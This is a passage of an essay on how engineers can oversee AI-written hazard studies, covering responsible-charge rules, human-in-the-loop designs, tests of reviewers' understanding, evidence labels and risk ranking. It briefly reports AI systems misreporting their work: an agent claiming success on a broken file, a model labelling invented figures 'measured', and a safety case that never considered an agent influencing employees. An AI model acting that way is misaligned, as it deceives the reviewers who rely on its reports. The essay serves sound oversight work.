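Interpretability here means how well people can understand the way an AI model turns its input into its output. Suppose the reviewer had a complete and faithful record of the calculation behind the relief-valve finding. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word, so a finding made up of 100 of these would take about 20 trillion. At one operation a second, the record would take more than 600,000 years to read. Even an excellent summary would explain how the model arrived at 10,400 kg an hour, but the engineer wants to know whether the flow will really get that high.

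In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can understand a phenomenon through a model without understanding the model's computation. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. People can learn from this model without knowing which programming language a simulation of it uses, or the path of any one coin.

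Schelling's model showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. At first, though, there was no evidence that real people choose homes as the model assumes, so it did not show that segregation had actually arisen this way. Sullivan calls such a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real phenomenon "link uncertainty", and argues that it hinders understanding more than the opacity of the computation does.

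She supports the argument by comparing three equally opaque neural networks. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with melanoma, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

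The third network classified people as gay or straight from photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But the pictures came from dating sites, and the network also used features such as grooming, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth, so its accuracy didn't show that this explanation, though clear, was right.

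Sullivan's claim holds only if people know at a high level what the model does, including how its developers trained and tested it, and if evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions how much of the difficulty comes from lacking that evidence. One can also object that the mole network gives doctors only a weak kind of understanding, because they still don't know which features of a photograph led to its result. That objection matters to engineers when they have to change a design. If a well-tested network flags a pipe layout as dangerous, they have a good reason not to build it, but they won't know which bend to move.

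Sullivan's distinction applies to the findings of a hazard study. A description of how the vessel might burst shows that an accident is possible, and finding possible accidents is much of a hazard study's purpose. To decide whether to spend money on the valve, the reviewer also needs evidence about this plant, such as the calculation behind the 10,400 and the valve's datasheet. The reviewer can check both without knowing anything about the language model that wrote the finding.

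Engineers already work this way with large simulations. Suppose a simulation divides the ammonia reactor into ten million cells, too many for anyone to retrace its arithmetic. Its developers have compared it with measurements at flows between 70% and 110% of the original design, and its temperatures were always within 8 °C of the measured values. At 105%, a reviewer knows what the result means and how far to trust it. At the 120% the owner wants, the reviewer knows the result is an extrapolation and can ask for a test or approve a smaller increase. The simulation's output is comprehensible for this decision even though its workings are not. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of ignorance about the workings "felicitous ignorance", because the decision depends only on the result.

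The reviewer does have to know which conditions the tests covered. The network that assesses moles was trained mainly on pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones, even if its overall score is good. Similarly, tests across a range of flows don't show what will happen if the plant also changes its catalyst.

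## What the responsible person must understand

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a document is responsible for its contents under state law. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, but need not have run every calculation. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition of the term, which requires active engagement "from conception to completion" and requires that the engineer, or people under the engineer's direction, make the engineering decisions. Someone who only reviews the drawings after others have finished them does not meet this definition.

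State rules also cover what the engineer must know. North Carolina's rule, as summarized in an ethics presentation from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026), requires engineers to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. They must personally know its limitations, direct it as it develops, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The licensing rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature use the phrase "mere assumption" for taking responsibility for work without having control of it.

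The ethics board applied these ideas to AI in a case that NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) listed as new. "Engineer A" used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of design documents for the same site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the designs only a cursory look. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The board ruled that Engineer A had sealed the designs without being in responsible charge of them. It accepted that the report was under the engineer's "direction and control", but criticized the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out technical citations.

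The ruling on the report is hard to reconcile with the definition, because A reviewed that text after software had written it. A had supplied the information for both documents, so the main difference was how carefully A checked them. The board compares an AI system to an intern. In this comparison, the engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the work only after understanding it. The comparison does not settle how much prompting counts as involvement. In the ammonia workflow, for example, an engineer can state a change in one sentence and receive a whole hazard study.

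Other bodies are also working on guidance. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate use. In the United States, *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the newsletter of NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, raises the question of how boards can evaluate AI-assisted work without lowering the standard of public safety. *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* (Woolston, 2026) reports that a New Jersey committee advanced a bill for a model policy on licensed professionals' use of generative AI.

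### Blame without control

In 2019 the researcher M. C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that blaming this person instead of the system can also keep a faulty system in use.

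Their main example is the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber had put an employee at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The driver was supposed to hold their hands just above the steering wheel, because touching it would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when it detected a pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software had no category for someone crossing the road there, and it spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

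The driver bore the criminal and civil liability. She had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have braked in time, so this is only partly a case of blame without control. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, and the warning came too late to help.

A stop button isn't enough if the person next to it can't tell when to press it. The philosophical idea of meaningful human control is meant to rule out such arrangements. In Zhu and colleagues' summary, a system under meaningful human control is connected to the relevant human reasons and to responsible people.

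The reviewer with time to judge 32 of 120 findings is in a similar position if their signature covers all 120. Unlike the driver, they can refuse to sign if their employer lets them. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and co-authors: the person must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and want to achieve the oversight's purpose. A memo from the employer can give the reviewer the power to intervene but not an understanding of the system. Some of the responsibility also belongs to the people who design, develop or oversee the AI system. NSPE (2023) wants them to meet the same standards as licensed engineers when the system directly affects public safety.

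### Three ways to put a person in the loop

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to distinguish arrangements that are all called "human in the loop". They start from an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may be wrong. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change which results are still possible. Stopping the program doesn't count, because a stopped program produces no result.

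In "trivial monitoring", the program makes no real queries, and the person can only stop it or let it finish. In "endpoint action", the program makes one real query and returns the answer as its result. For example, an AI system proposes three replacement valves and the engineer picks one. In "involved interaction", the program makes more than one query, possibly without limit, and uses each answer in its later work. Computer scientists would call these a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

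The classification describes what a person can change, not what they understand. An engineer who can only accept or reject the ammonia plant's hazard study is doing trivial monitoring, however hard they think about it. Someone who answers 50 real queries at random still counts as being in an involved interaction. The mathematics also doesn't account for human limits, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 1,048,576 results, and that choice would be classified as an endpoint action even though nobody could perform it.

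Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction, because each query reveals something about what the program is doing and turns one large black box into several smaller ones. However, they argue that it unavoidably makes responsibility harder to assign. With trivial monitoring or endpoint action, an investigator can point to the person's one decision, but after a long exchange, it may be impossible to tell which answer or piece of computation led to a failure.

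The tension is real, but "unavoidable" seems too strong. If the system records the engineer's 20 answers, an investigator can rerun the program 20 times, changing one answer each time. This would often show which answers mattered, though it won't reveal every interaction between them, and a language model may respond differently on each run. Responsible charge also assigns responsibility by role, so the engineer who seals the study is responsible for it whether or not anyone can trace each error. Trivial monitoring makes attribution clear, but that is of little use if the wrong person is held responsible, as arguably happened in the Uber case.

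The paper suggests learning from British asbestos law in cases where nobody can trace the cause. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. A court could similarly divide liability among an engineer, an employer and an AI developer.

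### The Understanding Basis

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues argue that time pressure and AI drafting weaken that evidence. They propose that organizations document understanding separately and test it. Their paper is about decisions to deploy advanced AI, but they consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system.

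An invented pump analysis shows how the method would work in the ammonia plant. Suppose a cooling-water pump needs 7.5 m of suction head to carry 20% more flow. Suction head is the amount by which the pressure at the pump's inlet exceeds the pressure at which the water would boil, expressed as a height of water. With the tank at its lowest permitted level, 1 m above the pump, only 7.3 m would be available, so vapor bubbles could form and damage the pump. The AI-generated analysis recommends raising the lowest permitted level to 2 m, which would provide 8.3 m, 0.8 m more than the pump needs. The reviewer has to decide whether to approve the higher flow on that condition.

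People who know the subject write the first document, the Understanding Basis, which explains why the understanding in the analysis is sufficient for this decision. They build it on Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases as claims, arguments, evidence and "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be wrong).

They first check internal coherence: whether the conclusion follows, whether anyone has looked for reasons it might be wrong, and how much doubt remains. They then check "tethering", the connection between claims and evidence. For example, the 7.5 m might come from the manufacturer's tests of this pump or from a textbook estimate for pumps of its size. They also list the simplifications, such as treating the water as free of dissolved gas, and explain why each is close enough to the truth for the decision.

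Finally, they compare the analysis with outside knowledge and explain any surprises. If a similar plant keeps its tank at 3 m, they should find out why. When Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a safety case for an AI coding agent, they read official British guidance on insider threats and realized that the case had not considered whether the agent might influence human employees.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

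The second document comes from the person who decides. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The person must support that claim for four objects of understanding.

The responsible person must understand four things. The first is the safety justification, here the argument that the pump will run safely at the higher flow. The second is the system in its context, which includes the tank, the pipes, the summer heat and the operators. The third is the decision itself, meaning what approval allows and what happens if it is wrong. The fourth is the choice of frame, meaning why this is the decision to make, instead of replacing the pump or settling for 10% more product. A reviewer might understand the first three perfectly and still answer the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame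 as a gate. The *Columbia* engineers had a similar problem when they briefed managers on whether the damage was serious and dropped the slide about getting pictures.

For each object, the person demonstrates five capabilities. Applied to the safety justification for the pump, they might look like this:

| Capability | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Reason | Shows from the figures why a level of 2 m is enough and 1 m is not |
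| Explain | Tells a shift operator why the level matters, clearly enough for the operator to repeat it |
| Predict | Works out what happens if the water warms from 30 °C to 50 °C (the pump loses about 0.8 m of head, and so the whole margin) |
| Challenge | Finds a way the conclusion could be wrong, such as a partly blocked strainer in the suction pipe |
| Revise | Says what to change if the strainer costs another 0.5 m, for example a higher tank level or less flow |

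Predicting is probably the most informative of these, and Barrett and colleagues also suspect it will be particularly important. A reviewer can repeat an explanation from the document, but has to work out a prediction for water at 50 °C if the document doesn't mention that case.

The tests are meant to make passive acceptance difficult. In one, an expert prepares six changes to the system, kept secret until the test, and the decision-maker has to predict the effects of at least five correctly or with good reasons. In another, the decision-maker searches a plausible analysis for two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are. In a third, they have 90 minutes, without AI help, to find at least two credible new objections.

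Four objects and five capabilities make 20 combinations. At half an hour each, testing them all would take 10 hours for one pump, more than the 8 hours the reviewer in the earlier example had for 120 findings. A company could therefore reserve the full method for its most important decisions, or test only the parts a decision depends on.

### Trusting someone else's understanding

Nobody can reconstruct every part of a large analysis, so the statement distinguishes two ways of relying on it. With "direct grasp", the reviewer can reconstruct, explain and defend a part themselves. With "warranted deference", they can't, but they know what the part does in the argument and have defensible reasons to trust the people who produced it, which they must write down. For the pump, "the manufacturer tested this model at this flow" is a much stronger reason than "the supplier is reputable".

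AI drafting makes deference harder to justify. A specialist who wrote the suction calculation understands it and can answer the reviewer's questions about their experience. Perhaps nobody understands a calculation that an AI system wrote, so the reviewer needs another reason to rely on it, such as a qualified person's independent check or good test results for the same system on similar calculations. The North Carolina presentation also tells engineers to leave work outside their competence to a qualified license holder, and an AI system doesn't hold a license.

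People can also defer in a chain. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who defers to the technology chief, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could justify relying on this chain. In one of their tests, a decision-maker has to say what they would do if they discovered that the technical team had not adequately understood a risk either.

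What the reviewer doesn't grasp goes into a register of "residual incomprehension". Each entry records how much the person grasps (not at all, the item's role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on grasping it. Two rows for the pump might read:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software calculated friction in the suction pipe | Its role only | No, only the result matters, and a hand calculation gives nearly the same figure | Record it and take no action |
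| The assumption that the cooling water stays below 30 °C | Partially | Yes, because at 50 °C the margin is gone | Check last summer's records, or defer to the cooling-tower engineer for stated reasons; otherwise do not approve |

The friction calculation might take a week to learn and would not change the decision, whereas the temperature assumption is one line long and could reverse it. A reviewer who spends equal time on everything unfamiliar will therefore waste much of it. The register depends on the reviewer noticing the assumption, which is easier if each figure in the analysis is labelled as measured, calculated or assumed.

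The statement also has a place for the reviewer to record unease about the analysis. The reviewer looks for a possible cause, such as an awkward fact that someone has played down. If the worry remains after the search, it becomes a defeater; otherwise, the reviewer records it as resolved.

### An untested test

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks, with a team of four playing experts and decision-makers. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. The team could not justify deploying the agent as first proposed, so they narrowed its use, added controls, and changed the decision to whether the company should pay for further controls and evidence. One register recorded no understanding of where the case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it.

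That is useful evidence that the method makes people ask good questions, but it doesn't show that the tests work, because the team devised them and nobody took them. We don't know whether people who pass make better decisions than people who fail, or whether five out of six predictions is a sensible pass mark. The participants had also helped to build the case. An engineer who receives a finished hazard study from an AI system starts with much less knowledge, and might find the tests far harder or learn to rehearse the answers.

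The search for over-tidy arguments was also limited. One participant wrote that the apparent completeness of the oversight argument "makes me wary in and of itself", but the Understanding Basis has "None identified" under pathological coherence. According to the method's rules, the remark should have prompted another look.

### If the AI system is more reliable than the reviewer

If an AI system becomes better than any reviewer at finding and checking hazards, a human check could make the result worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 findings are wrong. A reviewer who catches 5 of these but rejects 30 of the 990 correct ones leaves 35 errors instead of 10. By this argument, making the reviewer study the pump wastes time and makes them more confident in overruling the AI.

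Zhu and colleagues ask what understanding would still be for if AI systems produced and verified results more reliably than people could. The models in the *SAFARI* test were nowhere near that reliable at rating hazards. Zhu and colleagues answer that people would still need understanding to work out what they want, to act effectively, and to govern choices they make together, and that they might also value it for its own sake. Even with a more accurate calculation, the plant's owner and neighbors would still have to decide whether 20% more product is worth the remaining risk, and who should bear it.

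Two hypothetical cases support the argument. In one, tests have already shown that an energy-storage material performs acceptably within certain limits, but two explanations of how it degrades fit the data equally well. Scientists want an observation that would distinguish between the explanations, while operators need to know the limits and recognize when something unusual calls for a specialist. In the other case, a community compares energy projects using forecasts that everyone accepts. People who first wanted the most power may come to care more about preserving land once they see the consequences, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

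The cases make the argument clearer, but they can't show that the proposed designs help people understand. Zhu and colleagues invented the cases and judged their own designs, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. They also found that simpler systems could meet the same needs if someone were responsible for following up on questions and correcting misleading explanations.

Their reply is more convincing for some of Barrett and colleagues' four objects than for others. It gives the reviewer a strong reason to understand the decision and the choice of frame, however reliable the AI system becomes, but much less reason to retrace the suction calculation. If such a system had a good record on both ordinary and unusual pumps, the reviewer could reasonably shift most of the safety justification from direct grasp to warranted deference. The reviewer would still need to know which kinds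 of pump that record covers and to recognize a pump it doesn't cover.

The legal duty is a separate matter. Zhu and colleagues note that not understanding something doesn't necessarily excuse an organization that was obliged to find out, though they allow that future institutions may divide responsibility differently. They also suggest letting AI systems finish a job while people learn about it afterwards, at their own pace. That could work for a repair that automatic checks have already verified. But they exclude decisions that require understanding at the time. Under the current rules on responsible charge, sealing a hazard study is such a decision.

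## Separating evidence from inference and assumption

A reviewer who can't tell measurements from guesses doesn't know which lines of a hazard study to question. An evidence class is a label, such as "measurement", "calculation" or "assumption", for the kind of support a line has, and it helps the reviewer decide what to check. For a measurement, the reviewer can open the test record and see whether the tested part matches the one in the plant. For a calculation, they can look at the inputs and ask whether the model has worked in similar cases. An assumption has no such record, so they can only ask how likely it is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

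### One sentence with six kinds of support

Suppose an AI-generated analysis of the ammonia plant contains the sentence "the bracket will survive 10,000 cycles". The bracket holds a cooling-water pipe and bends once each time the pump starts. The pump starts twice a day, so 10,000 cycles would take almost 14 years. The reviewer has to decide whether to approve the bracket for ten years, which is 7,300 cycles.

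The table shows how that decision changes with the class of the sentence. The figures are invented, and the six classes are an unofficial working scale.

| Evidence class | What might lie behind the sentence | What the reviewer can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Six brackets of this design went through 10,000 cycles at the plant's load without cracking | Approve, after checking that the test conditions match the plant |
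| Calculated within the validated range | A fatigue model predicts 40,000 cycles at a load of 4 kN. In tests in dry air at loads up to 5 kN, it was never wrong by more than a factor of three | Approve, because a third of 40,000 is still more than 13,000 |
| Calculated outside the validated range | The same model predicts 40,000 cycles, but this bracket will be in damp air, and corrosion speeds up cracking | Ask for a test in damp air, or approve a short period with inspections |
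| Inferred | A similar bracket on the next pump has lasted eight years | Approve a shorter period, because eight years is only 5,840 cycles |
| Assumed | The analysis took the figure from the design brief in order to get on with studying the pipe | Find out what happens if the bracket breaks, and check the figure if that matters |
| Not examined | Nobody has looked at fatigue | Strike out the sentence and have someone do the work |

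The two calculations give the same number, so a reader who saw only the number would treat them alike. But nobody knows whether the factor of three still holds in damp air.

A statement's class (evidence, inference or assumption) describes the kind of support it has, not how strong that support is. A calculation with a good record can provide stronger support than a handful of tests. For example, a design in which 39% of brackets crack early would still pass six tests out of six about one time in 20.

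A calculation's inputs can also make it weaker than its class suggests. Suppose nobody has measured the 4 kN load, and the bracket's life falls with the fifth power of the load. If the real load is 20% higher, the bracket's life falls by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, to 16,000 cycles. If the model also overestimates life by a factor of three, the bracket lasts about 5,400 cycles, or a little over seven years. The load is still within the validated range, but approving the bracket for ten years was a mistake.

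It seems better to keep the class of the calculation and name the assumption that could reverse the result than to give every statement the class of its weakest input. Almost every engineering calculation depends on some assumption, so classifying by weakest input would label nearly everything "assumed" and make the labels useless.

### Information, assumption and judgment in intelligence work

American intelligence agencies already have a rule like this, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It came out of a 2004 intelligence reform law, which, according to the Belfer Center (2024), required a designated person or office to ensure that finished intelligence was timely, objective and properly analyzed. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was one of the documents behind the reform. According to the National Intelligence University, it was among the estimates that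 used the language of confidence without explaining it.

The current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015, with later technical amendments), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It sets nine "tradecraft standards" for every analytic product. Under the third, analysts should distinguish clearly between the underlying information and their own assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument. Judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions.

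Analysts should state an assumption explicitly if it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how their judgments would be affected if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change those judgments. For the bracket, a note like this would help the reviewer more than the word "assumed" alone: "We assumed a load of 4 kN. At 4.8 kN the bracket may last only seven years. A strain gauge on the bracket would settle this within a day."

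The second standard separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the directive ties each term to a range, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence refers to how strong the basis for the judgment is. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive prohibits combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very probable".

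ICD 203 has no separate class for calculations, so an engineer can't use it unchanged. Under its definitions, all three predictions about the bracket, the two from the model and the one from the neighboring bracket, would be judgments.

### Whether people apply the standards consistently

Labels are useful only if different people would assign the same ones. In one test of the directive, 15 independent raters used a rubric based on its criteria to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Although the raters were trained and had calibrated their scoring, individual ratings had poor reliability. Combining the scores of several raters gave more reliable results.

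A companion study, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, is more favorable, concluding that evaluations based on the directive are at least fairly reliable and that training may substantially improve raters' agreement with each other and with experts. But even consistent ratings could be measuring the wrong thing. van Gelder (2019) argues in *The ODNI Rating Scale* that the validity of the official scale for scoring reports is untested, because there is no gold standard to compare the scores with.

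The raters in these studies judged whole reports, often on vague qualities such as how well a report explains uncertainty. Deciding whether one sentence about a bracket reports a test or a calculation should be easier, though people will probably disagree about whether some statements are "inferred" or "assumed". Until someone tests this with engineers, it would be sensible to have two people classify the few statements a decision depends on.

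The National Intelligence University (2024) reports that some critics find the tradecraft standards too elementary to contribute much to good analysis. Supporters and many critics still agree that the standards are better than what came before. An analysis can label every assumption correctly and still be bad because the assumptions are foolish.

### What NASA's decision-makers must be told

NASA has a more detailed rule for one kind of evidence, the results of models and simulations. An earlier NASA handbook traces the rule to the *Columbia* investigation, which called for improvements in how the agency developed, documented and operated its models. The chief engineer's office then wanted a standard way to assess the models' credibility. NASA published an interim version of the rule in 2006 and the first full version in 2008.

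The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), defines the "domain of validation" as the set of inputs for which a model's results compare favorably with a referent, such as test data. The model's limits are the wider range in which the software still produces results. In damp air, the fatigue model is within its limits but outside its domain of validation, because it runs normally but nobody has compared its result with a test.

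Engineers who use a model outside its validated domain must attach a warning, called a placard, to the results. The placard must state which type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. For the foam that hit *Columbia*, it would have had to state that the debris was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces.

The standard also requires reports to decision-makers to warn explicitly of violated assumptions, exceeded limits, error messages and known defects, with at least a qualitative estimate of the effect of each. If evidence on any of these points is missing, the report must warn of that too. It must also cover the uncertainty of the results, with numbers, a description in words, or a clear statement that no estimate is available.

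A reader who sees "40,000 cycles" with no range may suppose that the figure is exact. Writing "40,000 cycles; no estimate of uncertainty is available" prevents this common misunderstanding. That statement is uncomfortable to sign under, and a reviewer who reads it knows to ask for an estimate.

Engineers must also rate how well they developed and used the model, on factors such as validation and the "pedigree" of the input data (the record of where the data came from and what happened to it). The standard sets no minimum rating, so each project chooses its own thresholds and reports the gap between them and the ratings. *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, published by the simulation software vendor ESRD, objects that these 0-to-4 ratings measure the maturity of a process and not the error in a prediction. The objection is fair, because a reviewer can't tell from a "3" for validation whether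 the bracket's predicted life is wrong by 10% or by a factor of three. The separate requirement on uncertainty is supposed to cover the size of the error, but engineers can meet it by stating that they have no estimate.

According to NASA's current handbook (NASA, 2026), the standard is also binding only where a program, project or other official directive cites it. The handbook applies the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, such as a neural network trained on fatigue tests. It describes the standard as less applicable to chatbots and similar tools that merely support the work, for which it recommends other criteria, and it excludes generative AI tools from its own scope. An AI system could therefore omit the placard when summarizing a properly placarded simulation result. Whoever specifies such a system has to require explicitly that warnings stay with the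 numbers.

### When a language model writes the label

Both sets of rules were written for people. An engineer who writes "measured" beside a figure is normally reporting something they did or read, and a colleague can ask to see the test record. A language model can generate the word the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, whether or not a test exists, so it may label a figure it invented as "measured".

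Wrong labels can leave the reviewer worse off than no labels. Suppose 50 of the 200 statements in an analysis are assumptions, and the model labels 45 correctly but marks the other 5 as measured. A reviewer who concentrates on the 45 will mostly use their time well, but is less likely to check the other 5 than if nothing were labeled.

One example is *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), an online fact-check of a claim about ICD 203 that an AI system appears to have carried out. The claim used "Remote" as the name of the lowest probability band. The fact-check treats this as a mistake, gives "Almost no chance" as the correct term, and calls it "unambiguous" that no source uses "Remote" for that band. Its summary page rates the confidence as "High". But ODNI's text lists both terms for the 1% to 5% band.

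The same write-up lists among its gaps that the system could not extract the text of the official PDF and relied on a reproduction. That entry was much more useful than the confidence label, because it would have led a careful reader to open the directive. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests asking an AI system for a record of what it opened and what it failed to open, preferably one that ordinary software writes as the system works.

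### Links, calculations and tests

The simplest remedy is to link each statement to its source, such as the report of the bracket test. Software can confirm that the report exists and contains the quoted passage. Confirming that the passage supports the statement is harder. The six brackets in the report might be made of a different steel, or the test might have used half the load, a detail given in the next paragraph.

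*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to comparing two versions of a long requirements document. For each change it reports, the language model must supply a description and exact excerpts from both versions. If something is new, the model writes "not in v1" in place of the old excerpt. Conventional software then looks for contradictions and warns, for instance, if a supposedly new passage closely resembles text in the old version. Another program, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, warns if the excerpts contradict the description.

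These checks apply only to the changes that the model reports, so they can't reveal a change it missed. Cheng and colleagues tested an earlier step, in which models find the relevant sections of the old document, using two versions of a public standard for automotive development processes. Three fairly small open models together found 79% of the sections in an answer key that engineers had revised. Filtering out doubtful matches raised the share of correct matches to 87% but caused a few more omissions, leaving about a fifth of the relevant sections missing. According to the paper, larger models reduce the problems but never eliminate them.

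For calculations, the language model can prepare the inputs and let an established fatigue program do the arithmetic. If the program is sound, its result follows from those inputs, and anyone can run it again. The program can also assign the evidence class instead of the language model, by comparing the load and humidity with its validated range and printing "outside" if either is too high. The language model can still enter the wrong load or choose a program that ignores corrosion, so the reviewer has to check the inputs and the choice of method.

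The result also has to reach the finished document unchanged. Cheng and colleagues describe a recurring failure in which an agent reported success and the intermediate checks passed, but assembling the final file introduced small errors. In one case, the model replaced a double colon with a full stop, and the file no longer compiled. Their system now keeps the last version that passed every check and returns to it when a later one fails. Prose has no equivalent of a compiler to catch "40,000" turning into "400,000", so software should insert important figures directly or compare the final text with the program's output.

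Requirements can also be linked to tests. Cheng and colleagues tie each variable in a specification to a named part of the system's design model, such as a state or a port through which components exchange signals. In their example of an automatic emergency brake, a new requirement might change the range of speeds in which the brake must work. The workflow turns this into a condition on the speed variable in the design, then generates tests that vary only the new limits. An engineer can trace each test back to the change that prompted it and to the part it checks.

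Such a mapping is especially useful for finding what nobody has examined, because software can list every requirement that has no test. The mapping can't show that a requirement is right or that somebody has run the test. If a specification calls for 10,000 cycles but the bracket needs to withstand 15,000, a fully traceable test will still check for the wrong number. Cheng and colleagues add that final validation may still need physical evidence, such as tests on a vehicle.

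Many people who use AI tools want this kind of support. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up 35 guidelines from a survey of 860 software developers at Microsoft. A year later, they asked another 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer to rate the guidelines. One guideline is to demand that AI back its claims with verifiable evidence and state its assumptions, reasoning, scope and uncertainty. Of those who answered yes or no, 99% wanted to adopt it. One participant wanted tools to flag uncertainty "instead of sounding confident when it's guessing". A smaller majority, 83%, wanted to prohibit AI from certifying the quality of its own output.

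The survey shows what developers want, but Choudhuri and colleagues leave to future research whether providing it helps developers find errors. The participants were software developers, who can often test a claim by running the code. They may also have been unusually interested in AI, since only 8.3% of those invited at Microsoft responded to the second survey.

Instructing a model in a prompt to give sources doesn't guarantee real ones, because the model may ignore the instruction or invent a source. One participant wanted human approval enforced by "actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is a program that runs automatically at a set point and can block the next step. A hook could also reject any statement labelled "measured" if its link doesn't lead to a test record.

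A link cannot verify that a statement is an assumption, because an assumption has no record to link to. A developer could therefore make "assumed" the default label and let the software upgrade a statement only when it finds a suitable test record or calculation. The software would then wrongly label a statement "measured" only if it found a misleading record, so a wrong word in the analysis would not be enough. The drawback is that many well-founded statements would keep the weakest label only because nobody had linked their sources. If the software upgraded 120 of the 200 statements, checking the remaining 80 at 15 minutes each would take 20 hours. A reviewer with 8 hours would still need to know which of the 80 could change the decision.

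## Ranking the findings and setting out the alternatives

A reviewer needs the statements in an analysis ranked by importance to find the ones that could change the decision. Engineers have ranked failures for decades, and their best-known method shows how a simple ranking can mislead.

### The risk priority number

The risk priority number (RPN) in an FMEA is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. A detection rating of 10 means the team has almost no chance of catching the failure in time. The team usually works on the failures with the highest RPNs first.

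Suppose a pump seal in the ammonia plant could kill an operator if it failed, but it rarely fails and a sensor would almost always give a warning. The team rates it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for an RPN of 40. A gauge that sometimes sticks and holds up production for an hour gets 4, 5 and 5, for an RPN of 100. Ranking by RPN puts the gauge above the seal, even though the seal's failure could kill someone.

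In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) objects that the ratings are only ranks. A 4 is worse than a 2, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so multiplying the ratings makes no sense. For example, if each step in occurrence means ten times as many failures, going from 2 to 4 makes a failure 100 times as common but only doubles its RPN. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings also produce just 120 different RPNs, some of which cover 24 combinations each. In an example Wheeler takes from the car industry, a hazardous fault that strikes without warning and a flaw in fit and finish both score 360. Each affects about one vehicle in three, and the hazardous fault ranks no higher because engineers are more likely to catch it during design.

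Wheeler suggests rating each aspect from 1 to 5, writing the three digits side by side and sorting by the resulting code, so that severity always takes priority. This can also give odd results, such as ranking a 511 (the worst possible harm, but very rare and easy to catch) above a 455 (a serious fault that happens constantly and nobody can catch).

The car industry knew about the problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), its earlier approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group's manual (AIAG, 2008) also suggested not using the RPN as the primary measure of risk. A team that followed this advice would have dealt with the seal, but a reviewer who runs out of time halfway down an AI-generated table sorted by RPN might never see it.

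### Action priority

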